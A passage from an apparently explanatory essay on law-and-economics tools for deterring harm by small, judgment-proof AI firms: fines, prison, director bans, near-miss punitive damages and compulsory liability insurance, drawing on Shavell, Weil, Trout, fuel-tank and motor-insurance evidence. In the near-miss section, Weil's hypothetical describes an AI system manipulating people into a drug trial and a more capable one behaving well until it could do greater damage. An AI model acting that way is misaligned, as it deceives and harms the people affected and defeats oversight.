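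How well this works depends on who pays for the care. In the running example, a founder who owns the whole firm bears the full $400,000 a year. Care would be worthwhile to that founder only if they stood to lose another $23.7 million on top of the firm's $3 million, and few founders have that much. Putting a house and savings worth $2 million at risk would make care worth only $30,000 more a year to the founder.

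A chief executive who owns a tenth of the firm is easier to influence, because investors pay for most of the care and the executive's share is only $40,000 a year. The executive would choose care if they were certain to lose about $2.4 million personally should the harm occur. An executive without that much money could pay the penalty gradually from future earnings. But companies often buy insurance for their directors, which removes most of this effect if it covers the penalty.

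Penalties can also be too harsh. The executive's share of the careful firm's yearly result is about $78,500. If the harm would cost the executive more than $15.7 million personally, the expected loss from the remaining 0.5% risk would exceed that share. Ignoring salary, the executive would then be better off closing a firm that ought to stay open.

Prison can deter people who have no money to pay a fine. In *The Optimal Use of Fines and Imprisonment*, Polinsky and Shavell (1984) compared the two punishments, including for groups with different wealth. Economists generally recommend fining offenders as much as they can pay before adding prison, because a fine only transfers money, while prison costs the public money and stops the offender from working. The case for prison is therefore strongest when offenders can pay little.

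The threat of prison deters less if convictions are rare. If every disaster led to a conviction, the sole owner in the running example would have to fear the prison sentence as much as a $23.7 million loss for care to be worthwhile. If only one disaster in ten led to a conviction, the sentence would have to seem as bad as losing $237 million.

Criminal law can still punish people after their company has gone. The Peanut Corporation of America went into liquidation in 2009 after a salmonella outbreak linked to nine deaths, and in 2015 a court sentenced its former chief executive, Stewart Parnell, to 28 years in prison. But Parnell had knowingly shipped contaminated food. A prosecutor would find it much harder to convict a founder who skipped some tests and did not know that the model was dangerous. US food and drug law does not always require such knowledge. Since *United States v. Park* (1975),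 an executive who had the authority to prevent a violation and failed to do so can be guilty of a minor offence without knowing about the violation.

Prison might also help collect fines from founders who have hidden their money. Polinsky (2006), in *The Optimal Use of Fines and Imprisonment When Wealth is Unobservable*, found that it may be worth imprisoning offenders who don't pay, so that richer offenders choose to pay and only poor ones go to prison. American courts could not fully apply this policy, because *Bearden v. Georgia* (1983) generally stops them from jailing someone who has made a genuine effort to pay and can't.

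A ban on running companies is milder. English courts can disqualify the director of an insolvent company for between two and 15 years if they find the director unfit. If a five-year ban cost a founder $300,000 a year in earnings, reducing the annual chance of a ban by 1.5 percentage points would be worth $22,500 a year, so the threat alone won't change founders' behaviour much. The better argument for bans is that they take careless people out of the business. Shavell's *Economic Analysis of Public Law Enforcement and Criminal Law* treats this effect, called incapacitation, separately from deterrence. Incapacitation doesn't depend on how founders weigh the risk, so it also works on overconfident ones.

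A court can issue an injunction before any harm occurs, ordering the firm to take a precaution or stop operating, and it can jail the people in charge for contempt if they refuse. In the running example, an order to take care would recover the full $1.1 million a year. But the court needs evidence of the danger in advance, and it can't recall an open-weight model after thousands of people have downloaded it.

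The firm's lack of funds also weakens orders backed only by financial penalties. The Digital Omnibus lets the AI Office charge firms for each day they ignore certain orders. This power mainly covers firms that built both the model and the product, and very large platforms. The daily limit is awkwardly worded, but it is presumably 5% of average daily turnover. For a firm with €5 million in annual turnover, that is about €250,000 over a year, less than the care in the running example would cost. The firm might therefore prefer to pay the penalty, unless the AI Office also took its product off the market.

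### Punitive damages after a near miss

In *Your AI Breaks It?*, legal scholar Weil proposes that courts make companies pay for the risk of a disaster before one happens. If an AI system does modest harm but could easily have done far more, the company would pay compensation plus punitive damages for the larger risk. In Weil's example, an AI system running a drug trial manipulates people into taking part, and some of them suffer terrible side effects and sue. A more capable system with the same fault might have behaved well until it could do much greater damage, so the court would award punitive damages for that possibility too.

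The proposal depends on how many near misses occur for each disaster. Weil reasons that with 1,000 near misses, punitive damages could cover a disaster 1,000 times as large as the biggest loss a company can insure. With only ten, punitive damages probably could not deter the most extreme risks.

A small firm has a much lower limit, but it takes much less to change its behaviour. Suppose the firm in the running example has ten near misses for every $100 million disaster, care prevents both in the same proportion, and every near miss leads to an award of at least $3 million. The chance of a near miss is 20% a year without care and 5% with it. Care saves the firm $450,000 a year in awards after near misses, plus the $45,000 it already saved. The total of $495,000 is more than the $400,000 that care costs. With five near misses per disaster, care would save only $270,000 in total, so the firm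 would not take care.

Weil's awards have an advantage over larger fines and over the punitive damages that Polinsky and Shavell recommend for injurers who often escape liability. Those penalties increase the bill for a disaster that the firm already can't pay for, while Weil's awards put the same $3 million at risk much more often. The drawback is that even a careful firm would have a 5% chance each year of an award that bankrupted it.

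American law would make awards of this size difficult. Courts usually reserve punitive damages for malicious or reckless conduct. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the Supreme Court indicated that few punitive awards of ten or more times the compensation would be constitutional, although courts have sometimes considered harm that could have happened. If a near miss did $100,000 of actual harm and the court awarded nine times that in punitive damages, the firm would pay $1 million in total. Taking care would then be worthwhile for the firm only if there were at least 24 near misses for every disaster. The court would also have to estimate how likely the disaster was and how much harm it would have done, and Weil accepts that nobody yet has good methods for this.

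Some near misses would never reach court. US bankruptcy law ranks punitive damages behind other creditors' claims, so a lawyer working for a share of the award would have little reason to sue a firm that was running out of money. The firm would have a strong reason to settle quietly and keep few records. *Law, public enforcement of* (Polinsky and Shavell, 2008) surveys enforcement theory, including work on self-reporting, where the usual advice is to set lower fines for those who come forward. Under the AI Act, whether the firm itself notified the authorities is already a factor in setting fines.

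Near misses are probably common where a product makes many small mistakes. An AI legal adviser that miscounts deadlines would lose a few clients' claims before it lost 2,000 of them, unless one update introduced the fault for everyone at once. Near misses may be rare where the danger is a single misuse, such as someone using a fine-tuned model to attack a power grid. Weil suggests that if such warnings turn out to be unlikely, governments may need to approve AI systems in advance, as they do new drugs.

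## Requiring liability insurance: how much cover, and what the insurer must be able to see

Fines and damages can take no more than the $3 million that the firm in the running example owns. Liability insurance can provide more because the insurer promises to pay what the firm owes its victims, up to a limit (the cover), in return for a premium. If the insurer charges just enough to pay its claims, the premium equals the cover multiplied by the probability of a claim.

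The firm has little reason to buy this insurance voluntarily. Suppose it bought $50 million of cover and then caused the $100 million harm. The insurer would pay $50 million, but the firm would still owe the other $50 million and would lose its $3 million, just as it would have without a policy. The first $97 million of cover would help only the victims. To protect all its own money, the firm would need the full $100 million. If it took no care, it would pay $2 million a year for that cover to avoid an expected annual loss of $60,000.

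Shavell's *On the Social Function and the Regulation of Liability Insurance* (2000) calls cover for liability beyond the buyer's assets "in a sense a private waste". In one example, someone with $20,000 faces a 10% chance of owing $100,000. Full cover would cost $10,000, of which $8,000 would go towards debt the person could never have paid. Very cautious people may still buy some insurance, and a start-up may well buy a small policy for claims it could otherwise pay itself. A certificate of insurance on a start-up's website therefore doesn't show that it is covered for the worst harm it could cause.

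A law can require the cover. Under a financial responsibility requirement, a firm must show a set sum in assets, insurance or bonds before it may operate. Shavell's 2005 article analyses the usual form of this rule, in which the firm may count both its own assets and its insurance. If y is the firm's assets, π the premium, c the cover and z the required sum, the firm must satisfy

y – π + c ≥ z.

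A firm with less than z will buy only the cover it needs to comply, because any extra would again pay debts it could otherwise escape through bankruptcy. It can't escape the premium that way, because the premium is due before any harm occurs, while the firm still has money.

### When the insurer can see care

If the insurer can tell whether the firm takes care, it charges a careful firm less. With π = pc, where p is the probability of harm, the rule gives a premium of p(z – y)/(1 – p). For the firm in the running example, with z at $100 million, the premium is about $0.49 million a year with care and $1.98 million without. Care costs $0.4 million and cuts the premium by $1.49 million, so the firm takes care.

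Shavell proved that a firm in this position chooses care as if it had z of its own to lose. The firm pays for the insured part of the expected harm through its premium, and it still bears the risk to its remaining assets. Its total yearly cost is therefore the cost of care plus pz, which is $0.9 million with care and $2 million without. The careful firm keeps $0.3 million of its $1.2 million gain, which is exactly what its business is worth to society.

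A much smaller requirement would make the firm careful. As before, it needs about $26.7 million at stake, so a z of $27 million would be enough. About $24 million of that would be insurance cover, and the rest would be the firm's own money. The premium would be $0.12 million if the firm took care and $0.49 million if it didn't.

| Required sum (z) | Does the insurer see care? | Premium | What the firm does | Firm's yearly result | Society's yearly result |
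|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | $0 | Operates without care | +$1.14 million | –$0.8 million |
| $27 million | Yes | $0.12 million | Operates with care | +$0.665 million | +$0.3 million |
| $27 million | No | $0.49 million | Operates without care | +$0.66 million | –$0.8 million |
| $100 million | Yes | $0.49 million | Operates with care | +$0.3 million | +$0.3 million |
| $100 million | No | $1.98 million if it stayed open | Closes | $0 | $0 |

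Setting z at $100 million rather than $27 million affects whether a firm decides to operate. With z at $27 million, a careful firm pays a total of $0.535 million a year but costs society $0.9 million. A firm with the same risks that gained $0.7 million a year would therefore stay open when it ought to close. With z at $100 million, it would close. The larger sum works less well under a negligence rule, because the premium then leaves out the harm that a careful firm still causes.

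### When the insurer cannot see care

An insurer that can't tell careful firms from careless ones has to charge them all the same, so the firm in the running example gets no discount for care. With z at $27 million, it pays a premium of $0.49 million and has about $2.5 million left to lose. Care would save it about $38,000 a year, compared with $45,000 without insurance, so it stays careless.

The $7,000 difference is a form of moral hazard, the tendency to take less care when someone else will bear the loss. In its familiar form, insurance pays a bill that the policyholder would otherwise have paid. Shavell's example is someone with $200,000 who could owe $100,000. With $80,000 of cover, that person has only $20,000 at risk. But if the same person could owe $1 million and had $500,000 of cover, they would still lose everything they had in an accident. They take less care in this case because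 they have already spent part of their money on the premium. If the premium is $30,000, they have $170,000 to lose instead of $200,000.

This loss of incentive hardly matters for a firm as poor as the one in the example, because the firm was never going to take care. The victims would collect $27 million instead of $3 million. But liability is an expensive way to deliver money to victims. Shavell cites a survey of the American system in which victims received only 42% of what defendants paid.

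With z at $100 million, the firm's expected cost is $2 million a year, more than its $1.2 million gain, so it closes. That ends the yearly loss of $0.8 million but gives up the $0.3 million a year that a careful firm would have been worth. No value of z does better, because the firm operates carelessly below $60 million and closes above it. Shavell found that where insurers can't observe how careful firms are, requiring firms to hold assets of their own may work better than requiring insurance.

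The Soviet Union banned all liability insurance, and many countries still forbid insurance against criminal penalties. Shavell argues that a ban can make people more careful if insurers can't see what they do, because it leaves all their assets at risk. A ban wouldn't make the firm here more careful, because it is already careless with its whole $3 million at risk.

Real insurers will usually be able to see something of how careful a firm is. Suppose an insurer's checks are so unreliable that it gives a careful firm only half the discount it deserves. The firm would then take care only if z was at least $51 million. If z was above about $65 million, the careful firm would pay so much for risks it did not pose that it would close. A regulator who required cover for the full $100 million would therefore shut down a firm worth keeping. The right amount of cover depends on how well insurers can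 judge care, so a regulator should find that out before setting the amount.

### Compulsory motor insurance

Motor insurers know a driver's age and record, but they generally can't see whether the driver is paying attention. Cohen and Dehejia (2004), in *The Effect of Automobile Insurance and Accident Liability Laws on Traffic Fatalities*, studied what happened when American states made motor insurance compulsory, using data on all 50 states and the District of Columbia from 1970 to 1998. Twenty-two states had such a law by 1975 and 45 by 1997, so they could compare states before and after the law changed.

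Insured and uninsured drivers differ in many ways besides insurance, so Cohen and Dehejia, in a 2003 working paper, used the new laws to isolate drivers who bought insurance only because they had to. They estimate that the laws cut the share of uninsured drivers by 2.4 percentage points, from a base of 12.9%, and that each one-point fall in that share raised traffic deaths by about 2%. They also found about 6% more deaths where states limited drivers' liability through no-fault rules, under which a driver's own insurer pays for injuries whoever caused them.

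These results are striking because drivers risk their own lives when they drive carelessly, whereas the founders of a software firm are rarely in physical danger from its mistakes. But the evidence on the laws themselves is weaker. If each point adds 2% to deaths, a 2.4-point fall in the share of uninsured drivers should have raised deaths by nearly 5%, yet the direct comparison of deaths with and without compulsory insurance shows no clear change. Cohen and Dehejia suggest that people who stayed uninsured drove more carefully because they were now breaking the law. They also stress that they measured only deaths, and that a full assessment would have to count the benefits of insurance to drivers and victims.

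The amount of required cover may matter too. *On the Road Again*, a study of 48 states from 1982 to 2006, found that a 10% higher minimum was associated with about 1% more traffic deaths. This is weaker evidence, because only ten states raised their minimums in that period. Both studies fit Shavell's prediction for insurers who can't observe how much care the insured take, but neither is much evidence about firms, which an insurer can inspect.

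### Insurance for underground fuel tanks

The best evidence that insurers can make small firms safer comes from petrol stations. Underground steel tanks can rust and leak fuel into drinking water, and the clean-up can cost more than a small station will ever earn. In 1988 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) required tank owners either to buy at least $1 million of cover per incident or to join a state fund offering comparable protection.

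*Risk-Based Pricing and Risk-Reducing Effort* (Yin, Kunreuther and White, 2011) compares Michigan, Illinois and Indiana, which all set up such funds. An owner typically paid $100 per tank each year, whatever the tank's condition, and a fuel tax covered most of the cost. By the mid-1990s the funds in Michigan and Illinois were insolvent. Illinois raised its fuel tax and kept its fund running, while Michigan closed its fund to new claims and sent owners to private insurers from July 1995.

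Those insurers charged according to risk. One company charged from $185 a year for a new double-walled tank to $1,850 for a single-walled tank more than 35 years old. Over 30 years, a double-walled tank saved its owner more than $5,300 in premiums and cost at most $3,000 more to buy. In 1997, a station with three bare steel tanks from 1975 would have paid $3,800 with one insurer or $5,610 with another, and a third would have refused to cover it.

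The researchers had records of about 236,000 tanks and every reported leak from 1990 to 2003. The table shows yearly leaks per 100 sites, leaving out 1995.

| State | Insurance after 1995 | 1990–94 | 1996–2003 | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan | Private, priced by risk | 6.51 | 2.56 | 3.95 |
| Illinois | State fund, flat fee | 5.23 | 2.82 | 2.42 |
| Indiana | State fund, flat fee | 3.62 | 1.84 | 1.77 |

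Leaks fell everywhere, partly because new federal standards for tanks were taking effect. But they fell by 1.53 more per 100 sites in Michigan than in Illinois, a difference equal to 23% of Michigan's starting rate. Yin and colleagues estimate that this amounted to more than 3,000 leaks avoided over eight years, which would have cost about $400 million to clean up.

Michigan improved more than Illinois, and about half of the difference came from sites that stayed open throughout, where owners got rid of old tanks faster. The rest came from sites that eventually closed. The leakiest sites closed sooner in Michigan, although no more of its sites closed than in Illinois. So the premiums improved owners' decisions about both how much care to take and whether to operate, the two decisions in Shavell's model.

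The researchers doubt that hidden leaks explain the result, although owners with private insurance may have had more reason to hide them, because a reported leak raised their premiums by 10 to 20%. Hiding a leak risked a federal penalty of $11,000 a day, inspectors checked a tank when an owner removed it, and buyers would normally test the soil before purchase. A more serious limitation is that only one state changed its policy, and it started with the oldest tanks and the most leaks, so it had the most room to improve.

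The study also compares private insurance with a flat-fee fund, so it does not show how stations would have behaved with no insurance. *Can Environmental Insurance Succeed Where Other Strategies Fail?* (Yin, Pfaff and Kunreuther, 2011) comes closer to answering that question. It found that insurance can lead tank owners to reduce risk efficiently where fines after a leak do not, because small firms escape the fines through bankruptcy.

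Insurers succeeded with tanks because a tank's age, material and number of walls predicted leaks and were easy to check from records. How far this result applies to AI depends on whether insurers can find equally informative facts about a model or the firm that runs it.

### Writing the requirement

The required sum should leave out harm to well-informed customers. Where only they are at risk, Shavell thinks financial responsibility requirements tend to do more harm than good, because safer firms can already charge more. The sum should never exceed the harm the firm could do, or the firm will spend too much on care. For a firm like the one in the example, if the insurer can observe care perfectly, the smallest sum that would work is $27 million, or about $53 million if victims won only half their cases.

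A law should also say whether the firm's own assets count towards the required cover. If it required everyone to hold $100 million of insurance, the firm in the example would lose nothing in a disaster, because the insurer would pay the whole bill. A deductible, the part of each claim that the policyholder pays, puts some of the firm's money back at risk and so gives it a reason to prevent harm. Research on a Portuguese motor insurer, cited in *On the Road Again*, estimated that a 20% deductible would prevent 1,518 accidents a year.

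But a firm can't pay a deductible larger than its assets. At most, a deductible would restore the weak incentive that the firm in the example had without insurance, which was enough for it to pay for a cheap precaution, such as a second look at each update, but not for full care. A deductible can also leave victims short if the firm can't pay its part. The federal tank rules deal with this by making the insurer pay the whole claim and then recover the deductible from the owner.

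Exclusions are harder to get right. Insurers generally refuse to cover deliberate harm, and Shavell would extend this exclusion to carelessness that was fully under the policyholder's control, such as deliberately ignoring a safety rule. An insurer that can't observe care in advance can agree to pay only if it finds, after an accident, that the policyholder had taken care. A policyholder with enough money to pay the claim would then be careful, because they would have to pay all of it if the insurer refused.

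This remedy fails when the firm is judgment-proof. Suppose the firm in the running example buys cover at the $0.49 million price for a careful firm, then doesn't take the care it promised. If the harm occurs, the insurer refuses to pay, the firm loses its remaining $2.5 million, and the victims go without the other $97.5 million. The firm's expected cost is about $0.54 million a year, which is $0.36 million less than the $0.9 million it would have faced if it had kept its promise.

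The law should therefore make the insurer pay the victims even when the firm broke the terms of its policy, and let the insurer recover what it can from the firm. The firm would still have only $2.5 million to lose, but the insurer would have nearly $100 million at stake, so it would want to check the firm before selling the policy and keep checking afterwards. For tank insurance, American law lets the EPA set similar limits by specifying which policy terms and defences are unacceptable, according to CustomsMobile's copy of the statute.

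Even public funds find it hard to refuse a claim when the damage has to be cleaned up. An EPA official told Yin and colleagues that state funds did not always use their power to withhold payment from owners who broke the rules. The official thought funding clean-ups mattered more than punishing those owners. Paying these claims protects drinking water, but a fund that pays every claim and charges everyone the same gives owners no reason to comply.

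Deliberate harm also needs a narrow definition. The required tank insurance covers damage "neither expected nor intended" by the owner, in the wording reproduced by the California Water Boards. If AI policies used the same wording and a firm released a model after its own tests revealed a dangerous fault, the insurer might argue that the firm had expected the harm. Firms would then have a reason not to run the tests. It would be safer to exclude only harm that the firm intended, and to require insurers to compensate third parties even for that.

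### Claims that arrive late

Many business policies cover only claims made while the policy is running. If a start-up fails in March and stops paying premiums, a client who discovers the damage in June may have no policy to claim on. The tank rules require insurers to accept claims for at least six months after they cancel or decline to renew a policy, as long as the leak began while the cover was in force. Six months is probably too short for AI, since someone who relied on faulty legal advice might not discover the error for years.

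A policy can instead cover any harm that occurs while it is in force, whenever the victim claims. This suits a service that stops when the firm does, but not an open-weight model, which other people can keep using after its developer has closed. If the careful firm in the running example released such a model and the risk of disaster stayed at 0.5% a year for five years, the total risk would be about 2.5%. If the firm closed after the first year, yearly insurance would charge it only for that year. A policy covering all five years, paid for at release, would cost about $2.5 million, most of what the firm owns.

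The insurer must also remain liable when the firm is insolvent, and victims should be able to claim directly from the insurer so that the money doesn't go to the firm's other creditors. Britain gives victims this right under the Third Parties (Rights against Insurers) Act 2010.

### Proof of cover and firms that cannot afford it

Someone has to check that firms are insured, preferably before they cause harm. In the motor study, checking insurance when drivers registered a vehicle cut the share of uninsured drivers by a further 1.7 percentage points, while checking after an accident had no significant effect. Even so, about 12% of drivers in states with compulsory insurance had none. Regulators told Yin and colleagues that compliance among tank owners was essentially universal, which is easier to achieve because tanks are registered and fixed in the ground. A small AI firm is more like a driver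 than a tank owner in this respect, because it can start operating without telling anyone.

A firm can lose its cover through no fault of its own. According to J. J. Keller, a compliance publisher, the tank rules require an owner whose insurer goes bankrupt to notify the regulator within 30 days of learning of the bankruptcy if the owner can't find replacement cover. An AI regulator could go further and require insurers to report every cancellation, as 35 states did for motor insurance.

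Some firms that ought to operate won't be able to afford the insurance. In Shavell's model, a careful firm with the same risks as the running example needs at least $0.5 million to meet a requirement of $100 million. In practice it also has to pay for the care before the year's gains arrive, which brings the total to $0.9 million. Shavell points out that a firm able to borrow against future gains needn't be shut out, but a loss-making start-up may not find a lender.

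The premiums so far also leave out the insurer's expenses and profit. If these added more than about 60% to the expected claims, the careful firm in the example would lose money and close. Those expenses include inspections, so inspecting the firm closely enough to judge its care could raise the premium too much for it to stay in business.

Petrol station owners made a similar complaint in the 1980s, when tank insurance was scarce and expensive. Many states responded with the flat-fee funds, which kept stations open but removed the reward for replacing an old tank. A subsidy needn't remove the reward for care. If a government paid each small developer the same fixed sum towards its insurance, a careful firm would still pay $1.49 million less than a careless one. But the subsidy would also keep open some firms whose gains were smaller than the harm they could be expected to cause.

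## Judging whether insurers can do this for AI, and who pays above their limits

A law requiring a firm to buy insurance can work only if an insurer is willing to sell it. The firm in the running example needs at least $27 million at stake, of which about $24 million would be insurance. In late 2026, a few specialist insurers offer that much cover for AI, while many ordinary business insurers are preparing to stop covering AI losses.

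### The market in 2026

Most American business policies don't mention AI, because insurers drafted them before generative AI became common. They probably still cover AI losses. Insurers call this "silent" cover, and nobody has priced it. In July 2026, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a specialist insurer, and co-authors from other insurers and AI labs estimated that more than 90% of insurers' exposure to AI agents was silent.

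Insurers have begun to remove this cover. *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), from the Washington think tank CSIS, gives a full account. In April 2026, the news site The Information reported that state regulators had approved more than 80% of insurers' requests to exclude AI losses from business policies. More than 60 insurers filed for such exclusions in 2026, mostly using three standard clauses that became available in January. Approval doesn't oblige an insurer to use an exclusion, and AIG has said it has no current plans to use the one it filed. Fathom, a nonprofit that promotes licensed private auditors for AI, sponsored the CSIS research, which recommends such auditors.

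Some of the exclusions are very broad. The insurer W.R. Berkley proposed one for claims involving "any actual or alleged use" of AI, so a plaintiff could remove a firm's cover just by mentioning AI in the complaint. *Why your clients probably aren't covered for AI* (Lucas, 2026) describes exclusions spreading through general liability and professional policies. *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says* (Saini, 2026) reports a warning from the chief executive of Marsh, an insurance broker, that a broad exclusion could create "real confusion and uncertainty". If a law asked only for "liability insurance", an AI start-up could comply with a policy that excluded all claims involving AI, so the law has to name the AI harms that a policy must cover.

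Specialist insurers do cover AI explicitly. The table lists some of their products, most of which CSIS describes. The newest is a policy for small businesses, reported in Insurance Journal's *Cowbell to Offer Standalone AI Liability Insurance for US SMEs* (2026).

| Insurer | What it covers | Limit or condition |
|---|---|---|
| Armilla | Wrong or invented output, poor performance, regulatory violations | Up to $25 million per client |
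| AIUC | Risks from AI agents | Up to $50 million per client, who must pass outside tests every quarter |
| Testudo | Lawsuits over generative AI | For medium and large companies |
| Munich Re | An AI system falling short of an agreed accuracy or error rate | Insurer and client agree the target in advance |
| AXA XL | Data poisoning, infringement of usage rights, breaches of the EU AI Act | Only for firms that develop or deploy their own generative models |
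| Cowbell | AI agents acting on a business's behalf | For small and medium-sized US businesses |

Some cyber insurers are also adding AI to their existing policies, as Coalition did in December 2026 (Insurance Journal, *Markets/Coverages*, 2026). Under AXA XL's condition, a small developer that fine-tunes an open-weight model might qualify, but a firm that sends its customers' questions to someone else's model would not.

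Armilla's $25 million limit is just enough for the firm in the running example, as long as the insurer can observe care perfectly. If the insurer gave a careful firm only half the discount it deserved, the requirement would have to be $51 million, which means about $49 million of insurance, just within AIUC's limit. A requirement of $100 million would mean more than $97 million of insurance, so several insurers would have to share the risk.

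Price may be a bigger obstacle than the limits. Trout puts typical yearly premiums for technology firms' professional liability insurance at 0.3% to 3% of the limit, or about $70,000 to $740,000 for the cover in the running example. But after talking to insurers, Trout expects them to charge around 6% to 10% for cover against AI catastrophes. Those rates are for the leading AI labs and may not apply to a small firm. If they did, the firm would pay at least $1.5 million a year, more than its $1.2 million gain from operating. It could pay at most about 3.2% and still afford to take care.

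### One fault, many claims

Insurance works best when losses happen independently. Suppose an insurer covers 100 careful firms like the one in the running example, for about $24 million each. It can expect $12 million of claims a year. If the firms' accidents are unrelated, it will get five or more claims in a single year less than once in 5,000 years. But if all 100 firms fine-tuned the same open-weight model and a fault in that model caused harm at all of them, the insurer would owe $2.4 billion, or 200 years of expected claims.

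This is why insurers' limits are so low. CSIS quotes Kevin Kalinich of the broker Aon as saying that insurers can't afford a mistake by one AI provider that turns into 1,000 or 10,000 losses. Even OpenAI reportedly has only about $300 million of cover for emerging AI risks.

Insurers have survived similar events in ordinary software. In 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike disabled computers around the world and cost insurers between $400 million and $1.5 billion. According to Trout, early reports suggested that premiums did not rise much afterwards. But cyber insurers had limited their losses with low policy limits and exclusions for catastrophes, so the episode does little to show that they could safely offer larger policies.

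An insurer can also limit its exposure by turning away firms once it covers too many that use the same model. That would protect its solvency, but if the law made insurance compulsory, the next firm to apply would have to close, even if it was careful.

The insurance law scholars Kenneth Abraham and Catherine Sharkey argued in May 2026 that concerns about whether AI is insurable would prove "exaggerated or unwarranted". They point out that existing policies already pay some AI claims, and they expect a separate market to develop, as it did for cyber insurance. CSIS notes that cyber insurance took about 20 years to mature.

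### Whether insurers would make developers safer

Even if insurers sell enough cover, they may not make their clients any more careful. Weil (2026), in *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, thinks they would. An auditor whom the developer chooses and pays has a reason to be lenient, whereas an insurer has to pay claims if it underestimates the risk and loses the client if it overestimates it. The insurer also has money at stake for as long as the policy runs, so it has a reason to keep checking the developer and to insist that it fix problems.

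Weil's main precedent is Underwriters Laboratories, which tests electrical products. It began in 1894 with the backing of fire insurers, who needed honest assessments of electrical wiring because they paid when buildings burned down. American motor insurers likewise fund an institute that rates the safety of cars.

Under Weil's proposal, the government would set a minimum amount of cover and check that insurers were solvent, but leave the technical judgments to them. Insurers would base premiums on the computing power used in training, safety test results and how the developer deploys its model. They would charge more when they couldn't tell how dangerous a system was, which would give developers a reason to be open. A policy would cover the developer's whole business for a year, and the insurer would reassess the risk if the developer released a model's weights or began a major training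 run.

Weil accepts that this does not work for extreme disasters. If a loss is too large for the insurer to pay, the insurer is judgment-proof too, and has no more at stake than an auditor. He would therefore make insurers disclose their risk assessments, hold them liable for false ones, and keep public oversight of the most extreme risks.

Schwarcz and Wolff are much less hopeful, because of what happened in cyber insurance. Companies didn't have to report most attacks, so insurers knew little about how often attacks occurred or what they cost. Attackers also changed their methods. Insurers did not foresee a surge of ransomware claims in 2019 and 2020, and responded by doubling or tripling many clients' premiums.

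Cyber insurers also struggled to tell which clients were careful. They relied on long questionnaires, which might show whether a company used multi-factor authentication but not whether it was set up properly. Brokers and clients pressed for light checks, and an insurer that checked more thoroughly could lose business to a rival. Most premiums therefore depended on a company's revenue and industry, so a company that improved its security often paid no less for insurance.

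Cyber insurers sometimes found it easier to reduce their clients' liability than to prevent attacks. They supplied lawyers who took charge of investigations and kept some findings out of written reports because a court might see them. This made lawsuits against clients harder to win, but it also kept insurers from learning which precautions had failed. Schwarcz and Wolff expect AI insurers to have the same problems, since developers can keep many AI failures secret and experts don't yet agree on the best precautions.

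Trout replied directly to Schwarcz and Wolff in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance* (2026). Trout is a research fellow at AIUC, which would gain customers if governments made AI insurance compulsory, but says the research was finished before the job began and that AIUC did not pay for it. Trout argues that cyber insurers have improved. They now scan clients' systems continuously, often with help from cloud providers, and largely agree on some basic precautions. AI insurers could start with better tools, because it is cheap to attack an AI system in a test and see how it fails. This shows that insurers can see more than they used to, but not that their clients suffer fewer attacks.

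The accounts also differ on how well cyber insurers priced the risk. Trout notes that insurers paid only 32.4% of their premiums in claims in 2017, even though two huge attacks, WannaCry and NotPetya, happened that year. Trout blames the losses of 2020 and 2021 on the pandemic, which moved office work into homes. But insurers can make money overall while charging careful and careless clients the same, and Trout accepts that the figures are weak evidence of how well insurers priced individual clients.

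Trout's second argument is that even without individual pricing, a premium based only on size and industry rises as a firm does more business, which discourages firms from expanding a dangerous activity. In the running example, suppose the insurer can't observe whether the firm takes care and sells it $50 million of cover. Expected claims are $1 million a year. Trout says insurers usually aim to pay out 40% to 60% of premiums in claims, so the premium would be between $1.7 million and $2.5 million a year, and the firm would close. That would end the harm, but the firm would be worth keeping if it took care.

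Both sides want better records of AI accidents. Schwarcz and Wolff would make reporting compulsory, while AIUC and its co-authors proposed a voluntary, anonymous database like the one American pilots use to report near misses.

### What this means for a small fine-tuner

Trout thinks insurance reduces harm when firms would otherwise have some reason to be too careless, such as a lack of assets, and insurers find it worthwhile to reduce that carelessness. Insurers make the most effort when a few clients each have a large policy, when the possible loss is too big for them to wait and learn from claims, and when they specialise in one industry.

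Trout therefore recommends requiring only the few leading labs to buy cover, for at least $2 billion each and only against specified catastrophes. A lab couldn't meet the requirement through an insurer it owned outright. Trout expects this to push the labs into forming a mutual, an insurer that its policyholders own together. If they didn't, the government could make insurers form a joint pool.

Trout's example of a bad law is one that requires a wide range of developers to carry around $100 million of insurance. Many insurers would compete for the business, put little effort into each small policy and exclude catastrophes wherever they could. Trout's industry contacts say that policies above roughly $100 million get a disproportionate share of insurers' attention. The policy in the running example is well below that. The "smaller" AI companies that Trout expects insurance to help seem to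 be companies like Mistral and Cohere, which are far larger than a typical fine-tuner.

Evidence from petrol stations in Michigan suggests that Trout is too pessimistic about small policies. The stations' policies were small, but they reduced leaks because insurers could check tanks cheaply. For small AI developers too, the cost of checking probably matters more than the size of the policy.

Some useful facts about a fine-tuner are almost as easy to check. An insurer could ask how many clients receive each update at once, whether agents have spending limits, whether a person must approve large payments, and whether clients can restore their files from backups. Although clients' reliance on the same model makes losses so dangerous for the insurer, it also makes inspection cheaper, because the insurer could test a popular open-weight model once and use the results for every client that builds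 on it. But fine-tuning can weaken a model's safety training, so the insurer would have to repeat at least some tests on each client's version.

These facts can also change quickly, because a start-up can replace its model in an afternoon, whereas a steel tank stays in the ground for decades. Weil proposes reassessing the risk after a major change, but this works only if the insurer learns of the change. A firm with $3 million of assets has little to lose by not reporting one, so the insurer would need automatic access to some of the firm's records. That access would resemble the scanning that cyber insurers now do more than the questionnaires they started with.

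Even a cheap inspection can remove a firm's incentive to take care. With $27 million at stake and premiums that just cover expected claims, the firm in the running example gains only about $5,000 a year by taking care. If it had to pay $50,000 for an inspection to get the discount, it would skip both the inspection and the care. For care to be worthwhile, the requirement would have to rise to $30 million, which is above Armilla's limit. The insurer could avoid this problem by inspecting every client and including the cost in every premium, because the firm would then pay for the inspection whether it took care or not.

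The low limits also weaken the incentive to make accidents less severe. An insurer that will never pay more than $25 million has no reason to care whether an accident does $30 million of harm or $100 million. The emergency shut-off described earlier would limit the harm to $20 million and save society $1.6 million a year. But the firm and its insurer can lose at most $27 million between them, so it would save them only $0.14 million a year. The firm would still buy the shut-off at its cost of $0.1 million, but if it cost $0.2 million, neither would have a reason to pay for it.

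For a small fine-tuner, Schwarcz and Wolff's account is the best guide to what will happen if a law requires insurance and leaves the rest to the market. The premium on a small policy pays for very little checking, even though Weil is right that insurers have a stronger reason to be accurate than auditors do. A regulator could make thorough checks more likely by setting a short list of facts that every insurer must check, so that no insurer would lose a client by asking for them.

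### Who pays the rest

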